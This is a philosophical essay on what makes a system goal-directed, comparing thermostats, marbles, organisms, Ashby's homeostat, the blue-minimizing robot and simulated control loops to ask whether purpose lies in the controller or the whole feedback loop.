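The same reasoning applies to animals looking for food. Powers treats a rat that has to press a lever several times for each pellet as a system that controls how fast food arrives. Suppose each pellet takes ten presses and the rat normally gets two pellets a minute, so it presses 20 times a minute. If the experimenter adds one free pellet a minute, the rat should slow down to ten presses a minute, and if the experimenter adds two, it should stop. Powers says the general pattern agrees with observation. A woodpecker would show the same kind of control if it drilled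 less when someone left grubs out for it and went back to drilling when the grubs ran out.

The test can also separate a goal from its benefit. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton, which rise and sink during the day. An experimenter can use artificial lights to establish that the plankton keep the light around them roughly constant. They probably benefit because something else varies with the light, which Okasha suggests is the risk from predators. In that case, the goal of the movement is a certain level of light, and its function is to avoid predators.

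The test excludes the marble only if the prediction takes the slope of the bowl into account. In a bowl whose sides curve with a radius of ten centimetres, a marble pushed by a steady breeze with a force of a twentieth of its weight settles about half a centimetre from the centre. On a level table, the same breeze would carry it more than 17 centimetres in the first second, and it would keep going. If the prediction ignores the slope, the marble therefore passes the test more easily than the heated room does, but if the prediction includes the slope, the marble fails because it moves exactly as far as predicted.

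The heated room helps to decide between these predictions. Even without a controller, it behaves a little like the marble, because a warmer room loses heat faster, which limits how far a crowd of guests can warm it. The prediction for the room includes this heat loss and leaves out only the heater's response to the sensor. *The Study of Living Control Systems* draws a dashed line around the control system and treats everything outside it, including the physical effects of the system's own output, as the environment. We can find that line by sealing the sensor, which stops the correction and leaves the rest of the room as it was. The marble has no sensor to seal, so the slope belongs to the environment and the prediction should include it.

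This is a reasonable way to exclude the marble, but in addition to the measurements, the tester has to know whether anything in the system senses the variable. The test is therefore more useful for finding out which variable a control system controls than for finding out whether something is a control system.

### Whether a goal has to be good for something

Bedau thinks the structural criteria fail because behaviour is goal-directed only if it has some value, which is not a structural property. A woodpecker's search feeds the woodpecker, and a governor is useful to the people who run the steam engine, but a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl need not be good for anyone or anything.

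He uses "good for" to mean more than "helps to continue". A plant and the whirlpool over a bathtub drain both need water, but only the plant has interests of its own, which do not depend on what anyone else thinks of it. Water is good for the plant because it serves those interests, while nothing is good or bad for the whirlpool. This leaves open why only the plant has interests, which some philosophers explain by saying that living things maintain themselves.

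The main argument for this view changes only the usefulness of the marble's movement. An animal might have a balance organ that works like a marble in a bowl, or a person might put a marble and bowl on a table to check whether the table is steady. The marble rolls exactly as before, but it now has a function and is part of something goal-directed. Bedau concludes that the value of the movement made at least part of the difference.

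The argument is clever, but besides becoming useful, the marble has become part of a larger system that already has goals, namely an animal or a person. Bedau anticipates this objection and points out that a solar system can contain a marble-like part without either of them having a goal. This shows that belonging to a large and complex system is not enough, but it leaves open whether belonging to a feedback system is. Nothing in the solar system detects and corrects departures from an orbit, whereas the animal uses the marble's position to correct its posture. The example also seems to give the marble a function rather than a goal, since the marble contributes to the animal's balance but the animal corrects itself when it starts to fall.

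The best reply for the structural view is therefore to require a particular arrangement instead of a number of variables. Tugby reports that several philosophers have required negative feedback for this reason. The requirement has to be fairly strict, since even a falling stone is under negative feedback on Taylor's loose definition. A stricter rule would require that something in the system measure the variable, and that the measurement control a separate supply of energy, which brings the variable back. The marble in the bowl fails because nothing measures its position and the energy for its return comes from the push that sent it up the slope. The heated room passes, since the heat that offsets the cold air outside comes from a separate supply. The woodpecker passes too, because it senses where it has found food and draws on its own reserves to look for more.

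A rule about internal arrangement also helps with goals that a system never reaches. Okasha argues that no definition based on behaviour alone can exclude the marble, pick out a single goal and also allow for failure, as when a salmon swims towards a home stream that has dried up. He thinks that goal-directed processes may have nothing in common except that they remind people of someone pursuing an aim. In his view, the most promising alternative is that they all involve an inner state that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour, though he admits that this is harder to defend for processes such as a tadpole growing into a frog. But the heated room's set point fits the description quite well, because the controller compares it with the measured temperature whether or not the room ever reaches it.

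The structural view and the value view disagree about systems that regulate themselves for nobody's benefit. Suppose a family moves out of a house for good and leaves the heating on. Bedau can say that the heating system still has a goal, because he allows, in a note, that it may be enough for someone to have believed or intended the result to be valuable. But if an identical heater, controller and room came together by chance on an uninhabited planet, he would have to say that this system had no goal, even though it would respond to a cold night in the same way.

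The structural view seems sufficient for predicting the temperature of the room on the planet, but it is less convincing about failure. If the controller stopped working and the room cooled to 12 °C, it is hard to see what would have gone wrong, since nobody had built the equipment or had any use for it. Saying that the room fell short of its set point only describes a difference between two numbers. If having a goal includes being able to fail in the ordinary sense, Bedau's view accounts for part of having a goal that the structural view leaves out.

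In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) also treat success and failure as central to goal-directedness, but they try to make them testable by experiment. In one of their examples, a blood clot is a success if it seals a wound and a mistake if it forms at the wrong time and blocks an artery. Such mistakes are possible because platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, react to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injury normally exposes, rather than to the injury itself.

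It makes no sense to say that a marble rolled back to the bottom of the bowl at the wrong time, so this approach correctly implies that the marble has no goal. Its implications for the heated room are less clear. The lamp beside the thermostat triggers the wrong response in the controller, much as a misplaced signal does in a platelet, but Hill and colleagues start from goals that keep an organism alive, and the thermostat is not alive.

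### Flint's broader class

The essay *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) takes the opposite approach and counts the marble as an optimizing system. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so despite perturbations. The broad set is the system's basin of attraction, a term from the mathematics of systems that change over time.

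Flint treats a ball in a valley as a weak optimizing system, and the same reasoning applies to the marble in its bowl. The ball ends at the bottom wherever in the valley it starts, even if someone changes its position or speed on the way. The system is weak because it withstands few kinds of change. A barrier halfway down, for example, would stop the ball. If the valley also contained a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, the robot could lift the ball over the barrier, and the whole system would be more robust. For Flint, the ball alone and the ball with the robot differ in degree.

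The definition still excludes many systems, and it distinguishes a resting state that a system returns to from one it merely happens to reach. Billiard balls come to rest, as the marble does, but if someone moves one while they are rolling, they usually come to rest somewhere else. A satellite that is pushed stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the water starts and ends there, so the target set is no smaller than the starting set. Spilled water also does not flow back in.

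It does not separate a resting state of the first kind from a goal, and Flint does not claim that it does. He sets aside whether optimization requires intentions, and he treats systems with goal-directed agents as a subset of optimizing systems. Dovetail, a research group that works on these definitions, similarly says that agents, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, are "trying" to bring about a change, which names the difference but does not explain it.

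Flint's idea of retargetability is more helpful. A system is retargetable if a tiny physical change can give it a different target and leave it just as good at reaching the new one. The heated room comes close to this. If someone turns the dial from 20 to 22 °C when it is 5 °C outside, the room settles at 20.3 °C instead of 18.5 and resists changes in the weather as well as before. To make the marble settle elsewhere, someone has to tilt the whole bowl or reshape it. This is because the thermostat has a separate part that sets the target, whereas the bowl's slope both determines where the marble stops and pushes it there.

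Even so, retargetability cannot be what makes an end state a goal. Flint points out that a tree is hard to retarget, because growing leaves of a different shape would require changing the genes in all of its cells. A woodpecker may be even harder to retarget, since no obvious small change would make it hunt for pebbles with the same skill. Yet a woodpecker has a goal much more clearly than a thermostat does.

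## Whether the purpose belongs to the controller or to the whole loop

Someone who wants a warmer room can turn the dial on the thermostat and leave the heater, the walls and the windows alone, which suggests that the goal is in the thermostat. But the sealed sensor counts in favour of the whole loop, because when we sealed it in its box, nothing held the room's temperature any longer, even though the controller stayed exactly as it was.

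### The argument for the whole loop

The case for the loop has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Having a goal is holding an outcome against disturbances.
2. Whether a system holds an outcome, and which outcome it holds, depends on every link of the loop.
3. So the goal belongs to no single link.

A link is anything in the circuit that passes a change on to the next thing. In the heated room, the links are the sensor, the controller, the heater, the air and walls of the room, and the connections between them. The first premise adopts the idea behind the control theorists' test. The second premise is a claim about how feedback works, and we can check it by changing one link at a time.

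### One controller in two rooms

Suppose we take the controller and its heater out of the first room and install them in a draughty one, which loses 300 watts instead of 100 for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. The dial stays at 20 °C, and the heater still gives 900 watts for each degree of error, with as much power in reserve as it needs. When it is 5 °C outside, the draughty room settles where

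900 × (20 − T) = 300 × (T − 5)

Multiplying out gives 18,000 − 900T = 300T − 1,500, so

T = 19,500 / 1,200 = 16.25

The first room settled at 18.5 °C in the same weather. The heater now gives 3,375 watts instead of 1,350, but the draughty room is still 2.25 degrees cooler. If the outside air drops to −5 °C, the draughty room cools by 2.5 degrees to 13.75 °C, whereas the first room cooled by only one degree. Although the controller is unchanged, the system holds a lower temperature and holds it less firmly.

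### Reversing one connection

Now go back to the first room and replace the heater with a unit that can cool as well as heat. With the right wiring, it adds 900 watts for each degree by which the room is below 20 °C and removes 900 watts for each degree above. Then an electrician swaps two wires, so that the unit heats a warm room and cools a cold one. It now adds 900 × (T − 20) watts, which is a negative amount when the room is below 20 °C. With 5 °C outside, the heat coming in equals the heat leaking out when

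900 × (T − 20) = 100 × (T − 5)

This gives 900T − 18,000 = 100T − 500, so

T = 17,500 / 800 = 21.875

At exactly 21.875 °C, the room could in theory stay where it is. But the net flow of heat into the room is the difference between the two sides of the equation:

900 × (T − 20) − 100 × (T − 5) = 800 × (T − 21.875)

The room gains 400 watts when it is half a degree above the balance point of 21.875 °C and loses 400 watts when it is half a degree below, so in both cases it moves further away. If the room stores one kilowatt-hour per degree, as before, its distance from the balance point doubles about every 52 minutes. Even a room that starts at the set point of 20 °C moves away from it. The unit is off at that temperature, but the room loses 1,500 watts to the outside air, and once it cools slightly the unit starts to cool it further.

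If the unit can add or remove at most 3,000 watts, the room ends up at either 35 °C or −25 °C. From then on, its temperature rises and falls by the same amount as the outdoor temperature.

The controller has the same set point as before and responds to each reading in the same way. Rosenblueth and Wiener allowed for negative goals, such as avoiding a lamp. Someone examining only the controller therefore could not tell whether 20 °C was a temperature to approach or to avoid, because that depends on two wires outside the controller.

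No part has a correct direction of its own, either. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, in *Design for a Brain* (1952), makes this point with a gas thermostat, in which a capsule swells as it warms and moves a lever that works a gas tap. The designer has to know six things:

- whether warmth makes the capsule swell or shrink
- which way the swelling moves the lever
- which way the lever moves the tap
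- whether that movement increases or reduces the flow of gas
- whether more gas makes a larger or smaller flame
- how a larger flame affects the temperature of the capsule

Even if the designer settled five of these, the result would still depend on the sixth. Reversing one of them makes a stable thermostat unstable, and reversing a second makes it stable again. Ashby notes that parts put together at random would have only an even chance of forming a stable thermostat, and he concludes that stability "belongs only to the combination".

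Ashby's conclusion is about stability, but the argument that the purpose belongs to the whole loop requires a conclusion about goals. Ashby can move easily from one to the other because he is willing to describe the behaviour of any stable system as goal-seeking, including a pendulum's. Anyone who thinks that a pendulum has no goal will require more than stability. But whatever else a goal requires, the reversed wiring shows that the controller cannot hold the variable steady by itself.

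### Organism and environment as one system

Ashby treats a living thing and its surroundings as two parts of one system, because each acts on the other. One of his examples is a person riding a bicycle. If the rider pulls back the right hand, the front wheel turns, the points where the tyres touch the road move to the right, and the rider begins to fall to the left. The organs of balance in the ear respond to the fall, and a trained rider's nervous system then signals the muscles to push the right hand forward again. The handlebar and the road are as necessary to this circuit as the nerves.

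People easily overlook the return path when everything is going well. Walking depends on information from the legs, even though it seems to need hardly any on a smooth pavement. Tabes dorsalis, a disease that stops sensory impulses from reaching the brain but leaves the outgoing impulses to the muscles intact, severely impairs walking. Its effect on a walker is roughly the same as the sealed box's effect on the heated room.

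Even regulation that seems to take place inside the body can depend on the surroundings. Sweating cools the body only if the air can take up more water vapour, and faster breathing removes carbon dioxide from the blood only if the atmosphere contains less than 5 per cent of it. For this reason Ashby warns that when he credits "the system" with a property, he means the organism and its environment together, not the nervous system. He adds that finding out what each part contributes may take a detailed examination, so a property of the whole need not depend on all the parts equally.

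He also thinks the line between organism and environment is partly arbitrary. We can count a sculptor's chisel as part of the mechanism that shapes the marble or as part of the material the nervous system is trying to control. The same is true of the bones in the sculptor's arm. A child has to learn to chew without biting its tongue, so even the tongue is part of the environment the brain has to deal with.

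The argument implies that a part does not have the goal of the loop in which it is a link, but the part can still have other goals, because it can contain a whole smaller loop. An antelope is one link in the loop that runs through the grass it eats, and it also contains a complete loop that regulates its blood sugar. When the sugar falls too low, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into sugar. When it rises too high, insulin makes the liver take sugar out of the blood. By the argument's own standard, the antelope can therefore have the goal of keeping its blood sugar within limits.

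### The homeostat

In 1948 Ashby finished building the homeostat, a machine meant to show how a system could become stable on its own. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The further a magnet swings from its central position, the more current its unit sends to the other three, and those currents move their magnets. If the units are suitably connected, all four magnets stay in the centre and return there when someone pushes one aside. Otherwise, the disturbance grows as it travels round the circuit and the magnets swing away.

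Each unit also has a stepping switch with 25 positions, which give random values for the direction and strength of an incoming current. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, its switch steps from one position to the next until the magnet comes back. The four switches have 390,625 combinations of positions. In one test with a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection by hand, the magnet swung away from the centre, and the first new position of the switch brought it back. He reversed the connection again, and three positions failed before the fourth succeeded.

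Ashby calls a system of this kind "ultrastable" and compares it with an aeroplane's automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary automatic pilot to the ailerons in reverse, it responds to a slight roll by increasing the roll, and never stops doing so. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but would then change its settings until it levelled the plane. Something similar happens in animals. Marina detached two of the muscles that turn a monkey's eye and reattached them crossed over, so that the pull that had turned the eye outwards now turned it inwards. After the wound healed, the monkey's two eyes still moved together.

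The homeostat supports the second premise in one way and weakens it in another. The support comes from a test in which Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they had to move together. This made the machine unstable, and it stepped through its settings until it became stable again. When he gently lifted the fibre away, it became unstable once more. The new settings worked only with the fibre in place, so nobody could have told from the settings alone that they were right.

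An ultrastable controller, however, would hold much the same temperature in the draughty room as with the reversed wiring, if it could find suitable settings for each. Its settings change, but the limit at which it starts to change them stays fixed, and this limit is a better candidate for a goal inside a part than the number on a simple thermostat's dial. But the controller still needs some kind of loop, because if its output has no effect on its input, no setting is better than any other.

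### Whether control runs both ways

Glanville thinks the parts of a loop share control. In his example, a wall switch turns a boiler on and off, and the boiler's heat turns the switch on and off. Most people would say that the switch controls the boiler, but Glanville concludes that each controls the other, that control lies between them, and that "controller" and "controlled" are only roles.

Influence runs both ways, but that does not mean control does. In the room with the on-off thermostat, colder weather keeps the switch on for more of the time, which holds the temperature near 20 °C. If the boiler controlled the switch in Heylighen and Joslyn's sense, something would compensate for the change in how long the switch stays on, and nothing does.

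This difference is between two quantities, the temperature and the state of the switch, so it does not show that control is in the switch. Glanville seems right that control is not in any one part, but wrong that the roles are interchangeable.

### Direction from a larger field

In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (2024), the biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock argue that a goal-directed thing gets its direction from something larger than itself, a view they call field theory. A field here is a large physical structure that surrounds a smaller thing and guides it. For example, a homing torpedo moves through the sound that spreads from a ship. Because the sound is present wherever the torpedo wanders within range, it can bring the torpedo back on course. In *Machine wanting* (2013), McShea adds that the smaller thing must also move somewhat independently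 of the field, since otherwise it could never deviate and return.

Sunflowers and dung beetles are among the living examples. A sunflower has mechanisms for turning its head, but by themselves they contain no information about where the sun is. If a passing animal bends the plant, sunlight provides what the mechanisms need to turn it back. A dung beetle uses the Milky Way to roll its ball away from the dung pile in a straight line, which gives other beetles less chance to steal it. Field theory also recognizes the role of mechanisms inside the beetle. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) calls some of them "undeniably necessary" and lists its visual system, motor controls and neural pathways.

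McShea and Babcock hold that the guiding field is always external to the thing it guides, but they add that "external" only makes sense once we have chosen a level. In a fruit fly embryo, chemical gradients tell cells where to form the head and the limbs. The gradients are external to the cells but internal to the embryo. So whether the guidance comes from inside or outside depends on whether we are asking about the cells or the whole embryo.

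Field theory separates two questions that the argument for the loop conflates: which thing is goal-directed, and where its direction comes from. The torpedo is goal-directed, though it gets its direction from outside. It is less clear that the direction comes from the field in the relevant sense. Roots grow down and shoots grow up in the same gravitational field. The Milky Way gives the beetle a fixed reference, but nothing about the Milky Way makes it a guide for leaving a dung pile. A field can provide information about orientation, but the system's inner connections still determine which way it goes.

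The heated room is also an awkward case because the air around the sensor is a natural choice for the field, but the heater changes that air, whereas a torpedo cannot change the sound that a ship makes. McShea instead treats the air as the smaller, contained thing, and the house, with its windows, heating and thermostat, as the structure around it. On that reading, the thermostat is part of what directs the air. But a house with the reversed unit contains its air in the same way and drives the temperature away from the balance point, so containment cannot be the whole explanation.

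Under field theory, a ball in a bowl is also goal-directed, with gravity as its field. McShea and Babcock regard goal-directedness as a matter of degree that depends partly on how many nested levels of fields and guided things a system has. This sensibly ranks the beetle, which has many levels, above the ball, which has one. But the ball still has a goal, which it would not have under the stricter rules about measurement and a separate energy supply.

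### The case for the controller

A defender of the controller can begin by rejecting the first premise. At −20 °C outside, the first room's 3,000-watt heater is already at full power, so nothing compensates for further cold. If having a goal just means holding an outcome steady, the equipment has lost its goal in the weather people need it for. It seems better to say that it still has the goal but is failing to reach it.

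The obvious repair is to require only the ability to hold an outcome in suitable conditions, but the controller may have this ability too. A controller whose sensor is sealed in a box would hold the temperature again if someone opened the box, and one with reversed wiring would do so if someone swapped the wires back. The heater would also help to hold the temperature if someone connected it properly, but only the controller has a set point. The defender's case therefore depends on how much the set point determines.

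Which outcome the loop holds depends a good deal on the controller. The two rooms settled at 18.5 and 16.25 °C because the controller was proportional. With integral action and a powerful enough heater, both would settle at 20 °C, and an on-off thermostat would keep either room between about 19.5 and 20.5 °C. Within wide limits, the walls and the heater would then make no difference to the temperature the loop holds, while turning the dial would change it directly. The second premise is therefore too strong, because which outcome a loop holds need not depend on every link. Every link still matters to whether the loop holds any outcome at all, since even integral action cannot make a loop with reversed wiring hold a temperature.

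The temperature a thermostat maintains also depends on its sensor, however. If the dial is set to 20 °C and a nearby lamp keeps the sensor three degrees too warm, a controller with integral action holds the room at 17 °C, just as it would if someone had turned the dial down by three degrees. The controller therefore stores a value, perhaps a voltage, rather than a temperature, and that value corresponds to 20 °C only with a particular sensor in a particular place.

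### Controlling an input

Powers, who analysed the rat at its lever, developed a theory that gives the defender an answer to the lamp example. In his perceptual control theory, animals and people control what they perceive by varying their actions, rather than controlling the actions themselves. A "perception" here is a signal that stands for something a sensor detects, and it need not be conscious. On this view, the heating equipment's goal was to keep the sensor's signal at the reference value (Powers's term for a set point), and it pursued this goal correctly all along. Both the signal and the reference value are inside the controller.

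One of Powers's models shows what this involves. A person uses a mouse to keep a cursor level with a target that moves up and down a screen. The model repeats three steps:

1. Subtract the target's position from the cursor's position, as they were a fraction of a second ago, to get the perceived distance.
2. Subtract the perceived distance from the wanted distance to get the error.
3. Move the cursor at a speed proportional to the error, upwards if the error is positive and downwards if it is negative.

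With suitable values for the delay and the strength of the response, the model reproduces a person's cursor movements to within about 4 per cent of their range. The first two steps take place inside the person, but the third also needs a mouse, a computer and a screen. If someone reversed the cursor's direction in the software, the same rule would drive the cursor away from the target. A person would presumably notice and adapt, as the homeostat does, but only by changing the rule.

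Perceptual control theory thus identifies more accurately which outcome a loop holds, and it places that outcome in the controller. But the controller cannot hold the outcome by itself, because the signal can return to its reference value only through the surroundings, so the defender has to concede half of the second premise.

The theory also complicates the idea that a goal is located wherever we find a set point. A householder sets a thermostat's dial from outside, but Powers thinks that an organism's reference values arise within it, with higher loops setting the reference values of lower ones. When a driver drifts to the left of the lane, a higher loop sets a new angle for the steering wheel, and a lower loop moves the arms until the wheel reaches it. The lower loop stores the angle, but the higher loop changes it from moment to moment. If storing a set point were enough for having a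 goal, each lower loop would have a goal, but a higher loop would keep replacing it.

### Dennett's enriched thermostat

The value in a simple controller might have nothing to do with temperature. The philosopher Daniel Dennett considers granting a thermostat a few beliefs and desires, such as the belief that the room is too cold and the desire to make it warmer. He thinks this grants it too much, since it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone attached it to other devices. Its inner state is about this boiler only because someone attached it to this boiler.

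Dennett supports assigning the purpose to the whole loop, because a controller that would serve a water tank equally well does not contain the goal of keeping a room warm. But he then imagines a thermostat with many more links to the world. It has an eye that can pick out huddled, shivering occupants, and an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are. It has enough geographical information to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses its fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping.

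Each addition makes the mechanism less suitable for any other job. An engineer can move the simple thermostat from a room to a water tank by changing two connections, but a device that buys boiler fuel and looks for shivering people would need thorough rebuilding to work there. Dennett concludes that as the links multiply, the device's inner states fit fewer kinds of surroundings, until in practice, though never in principle, they fit only one. If moved, a device with many links would also detect that its surroundings had changed and go into a state that suited the new ones, whereas the simple controller in the draughty room carried on as before.

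This limits how far we can generalise from the transplanted controller. The simple controller contains so little that its goal depends almost entirely on its surroundings. Someone who opened up the enriched thermostat could probably work out that its goal was to keep people warm, even if it was disconnected on a bench. Dennett's example therefore weakens the claim that every link helps determine which outcome is the goal, and weakens it more for richer devices. It doesn't affect the other half of the premise, since the device on the bench is not keeping anyone warm.

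A theorem that Conant and Ashby published in 1970 might seem to lead to the same conclusion for regulators in general. They prove that, under broad conditions, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. They infer that a brain must form models of its environment insofar as it is to keep the organism alive successfully and efficiently. If so, such a regulator already contains much of the loop.

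But the theorem is about the best and simplest regulators, and many working ones are neither. The heated room's controller applied the same rule in two rooms that lose heat at very different rates, so it can hardly have matched the structure of both. Under the theorem, a regulator's success also depends on how well it matches its surroundings, which is a relation between the two. The theorem therefore implies that the controller has a richer internal structure, but not that it is independent of the rest of the loop.

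### Depending on a link and belonging to it

Even if both premises are granted, the argument still has to show that when an outcome depends on every link, no single link can have that outcome as its goal. Swimming depends on water as well as on muscles, but only the swimmer swims. The homing torpedo is a harder case for the argument, because its loop runs through the sea and depends on the noise of the target ship, yet nobody would say that the ship has a share in the goal of sinking it.

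One of Ashby's experiments raises a similar problem. He connected three units of the homeostat and trained them so that when he moved the first magnet, the second would move the opposite way. Whenever the second moved the same way, he pushed the third to an extreme position, which made the machine change its settings. The machine gave the wrong response twice and the right one from the third test onwards. Ashby counts the trainer as part of the system, since some of the feedback passed through him. But it would be strange to attribute the goal of the training partly to the magnets, since only Ashby had a reason to prefer one response to the other.

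Ashby treats a bird, the butterfly it is chasing, and the air as a single system, because each animal's movements change what the other sees. If goals belonged only to the whole system, this one would have both the goal of closing the gap between the animals and the goal of widening it.

A defender of the loop can reply that there are two loops, linked by the distance between the animals. One corrects that distance through the bird's nerves and wings, and the other through the butterfly's. This is a fair description, but it distinguishes the loops by the animals they run through, which is a good reason to say that the bird has the goal of catching the butterfly and the butterfly has the goal of getting away.

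The loop's defender would do better to make a weaker claim, that a part can have a goal, but only if it belongs to a loop that can hold the outcome and the part itself contains enough of what makes that outcome the goal. The bird meets both conditions. It can chase a different butterfly through different air, and if its wings respond a little differently after an injury, it can probably learn to correct for that. The simple thermostat meets the first condition when it is wired correctly, but it hardly meets the second, because if the wires were reversed, it would keep heating a hot room until someone swapped them back.

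## Whether a running program has purposes

The controller in a thermostat can be a short program. Once a minute it reads the sensor, subtracts the reading from 20, multiplies the difference by 900 and sets the heater to that many watts. We can record everything such a program receives and play it back later, which is hard to do with an animal. This lets us run the same controller twice, once inside a closed loop and once outside it.

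### A live sensor and a recording

On Monday night the program heats the room from the earlier examples. At midnight the outside air drops from 5 to −5 °C. As before, the room cools from 18.5 towards 17.5 °C while the heater's power rises from 1,350 to nearly 2,250 watts. We record every reading.

On Tuesday night we unplug the sensor and play the recording into the program from midnight. The program starts in the same state as before, so every subtraction and multiplication gives the same result, and the heater's power rises along the same curve. But this time it stays at 5 °C outside, and the extra heat has no extra loss to offset. By eight in the morning the room has warmed from 18.5 to about 23 °C. If the heater stayed at 2,250 watts, the room would settle where

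2,250 = 100 × (T − 5), so T = 27.5

If Tuesday's weather had been exactly like Monday's, the room would have followed Monday's temperature curve too, and neither the program nor the thermometer would have shown any difference. As with the sealed sensor, the difference would have appeared only when something else disturbed the room.

The replay is a harder case for the controller's defenders than the sealed sensor was. With the sensor sealed, the controller always read 18.5 °C and had nothing to respond to, so perhaps it was only idle. In Tuesday's replay, however, the program goes through every step it takes when correcting for a cold night, yet it corrects for nothing. So nobody could tell from the program's internal steps alone whether it was regulating anything.

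A controller program running on recorded data may still have a purpose. Suppose someone plays last night's footage to a security guard, who takes it for a live picture. He isn't protecting the building, but he is still trying to. A defender of the controller can say that the program is likewise pursuing its goal on false information. But the guard has a stronger claim to a purpose than the program does. He could look out of the window, and if he did he would stop watching the screen. The program has no other source of information, and none of its steps checks whether its output has had any effect.

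The replay also doesn't show anything special about computers, because we could do the same with a steam engine. We could record how fast the engine's shaft turned on Monday and use a motor to spin the governor at the same speeds on Tuesday. The governor's arms would rise and fall as before while the engine stood still.

### Bateson's larger circuit

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson argued in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972) that a computer is only an arc of a larger circuit, which also includes a person and an environment. Bateson was writing about whether computers think, but a similar point applies to purpose in the replay. On Monday the program is an arc of a circuit that runs through the heater, the air and the sensor. The program still runs on Tuesday, but no longer as part of that circuit.

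The person seems unnecessary, since the heated room regulates itself while everyone is asleep. The word "only" is also questionable, because it implies that a computer never contains a complete circuit of its own.

### The blue-minimizing robot

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a 2011 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a robot with a camera, a laser and a simple program. The robot repeatedly moves forward a little and sweeps its camera across the scene. If part of the image is blue enough, it stops, fires its laser at that spot and moves on. Someone watching would probably say its goal was to rid the world of blue objects.

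Alexander then makes two changes. In the first, a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object, and the robot keeps firing at the hologram and ignores the projector. In the second, someone covers the camera with a lens that inverts colours, and the robot starts shooting yellow objects. It doesn't resist the lens or correct for it, because its program has no step for doing either. Alexander concludes that the robot isn't minimizing anything. He calls it a "behavior-executor", and says that the goal of destroying blue things belonged to the people who built it.

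The reply from control theory is that Alexander has left out the robot's surroundings. Where the laser destroys blue objects, firing reduces the amount of blue in view, so the number of blue objects is a controlled variable with a set point of zero. Similarly, a thermostat on a workbench seems only to react, and it holds a temperature only when it is part of a heated room. On this view, the hologram is a disturbance that the robot cannot overcome. The robot's failure to remove it doesn't show that the robot lacks a goal, just as a heating system's failure to keep a room warm on an extremely cold night doesn't show that the system lacks one.

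The reply is right that the surroundings matter, but it picks the wrong variable, and the two changes help to find a better one. The hologram opens the loop. However often the robot fires, the camera registers as much blue as before, just as the heater could not warm the sensor in its sealed box. The lens leaves the loop closed, because destroying a yellow object still removes blue from the image. With the lens, the robot is like the thermostat with a lamp beside it, which kept its sensor's temperature steady while the room cooled. The robot therefore controls the blue in its camera image. Alexander anticipates descriptions of this kind and objects that a goal with special clauses for lenses and holograms is like a curve fitted too closely to the data. But this description needs no clause for holograms, since the robot simply fails to remove them from its image.

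Whether the robot controls anything depends on whether its next sweep covers the spot where it has just fired. The story leaves this open, and it could depend on how far the robot moves in one forward step. If the sweep covers the spot, a surviving object draws another shot and a destroyed one doesn't, so the result of firing affects what the robot does next. If the robot has already moved past the spot, it gets no feedback from the shot. It would then resemble the striking snake of the 1943 paper, which cannot correct its strike once it has begun.

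We could also use a stricter test, on which a system has a goal only if it protects that goal from interference. A robot with the goal of destroying blue objects would then stop anyone from fitting the lens. The blue-minimizing robot fails this test, but so does every thermostat, since anyone can turn its dial. A loop can hold a variable steady without the further ability to protect its goal.

### Simulated loops

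A program can also simulate both the controller and the room. One part of it calculates the heater's power from the temperature, as before. Another part stores a number, T, for the room's temperature and updates it once every simulated minute, with A for the temperature outside:

new T = T + (heater power − 100 × (T − A)) / 60,000

The divisor is 60,000 because the room stores one kilowatt-hour per degree, so a surplus of 1,000 watts warms it by a sixtieth of a degree per minute. If we change A from 5 to −5, T falls from 18.5 to 17.5 and stays there. If we overwrite T with 12, it climbs back. The controlling part's output changes T, and T is in turn its input, so the loop is closed even though no signal leaves the computer.

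A simulated heater produces no heat, which limits what the loop's goal could be, since the loop holds a number steady rather than a temperature. But the number is a physical state of the computer's memory, and the program restores it after someone interferes with it. Bateson's "only" is therefore too strong for a program like this one, which contains a complete circuit.

We can repeat the replay inside the simulation by recording the values of T and feeding them to the controlling part alone. Changing T then has no effect on the heater's power, so the loop is open. If we instead rerun the whole simulation from the same starting point, every step is also the same as before, but the loop is closed because the program calculates each new reading from the heater's latest output. The loop was open on Tuesday because the readings no longer depended on the heater's output, not because they were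 repeated.

A better reason to doubt that the simulated thermostat has a goal comes from comparing it with a simulated marble in a bowl, which also returns to the bottom after we overwrite its position. We could tell the physical heated room from the physical marble because the room has a sensor and a separate energy supply. In the simulation, one line of code calculates the heater's power from a temperature, another calculates the pull of gravity from a position, and the same electricity runs both. The arithmetic alone doesn't show which is a controller and which is a slope. We need to know what the numbers stand for, and that depends on whoever wrote or uses the program. A simulated loop can hold a variable steady by itself, but the case for calling the result a goal depends more on someone's interpretation than it does for a physical thermostat.

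### The Turing machine as a loop

A more general argument is that computation itself involves a loop. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised computer with three parts: a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a program that specifies what the head writes and where it moves next. People usually describe the tape as supplying input and receiving output. In *Conscious Enactive Computation*, Estrada (2018) discusses Villalobos and Dewhurst's view that the machine and the tape instead form a closed loop, as a thermostat and a house do. The head changes the tape, and the tape determines what the head does next.

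The dispute is about enactivism, which bases purpose on how living things build and maintain themselves. Enactivists have often contrasted the circular organisation of an organism with the straight line from input to output in a computer. Reading a running program as a loop challenges that contrast. Estrada replies that one loop is not enough for purpose, because a thermostat and a house do not build themselves, and neither do a Turing machine's head and tape.

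The comparison with the thermostat has a simpler problem, which shows up when we look at particular programs.

| Program | Does the head read what it wrote? | Does it correct a disturbance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writes a 1, moves right and repeats for ever | No | No |
| Flips one cell between 0 and 1 for ever | Yes | No |
| Sweeps back and forth over ten cells and replaces every 0 with a 1 | Yes | Yes |

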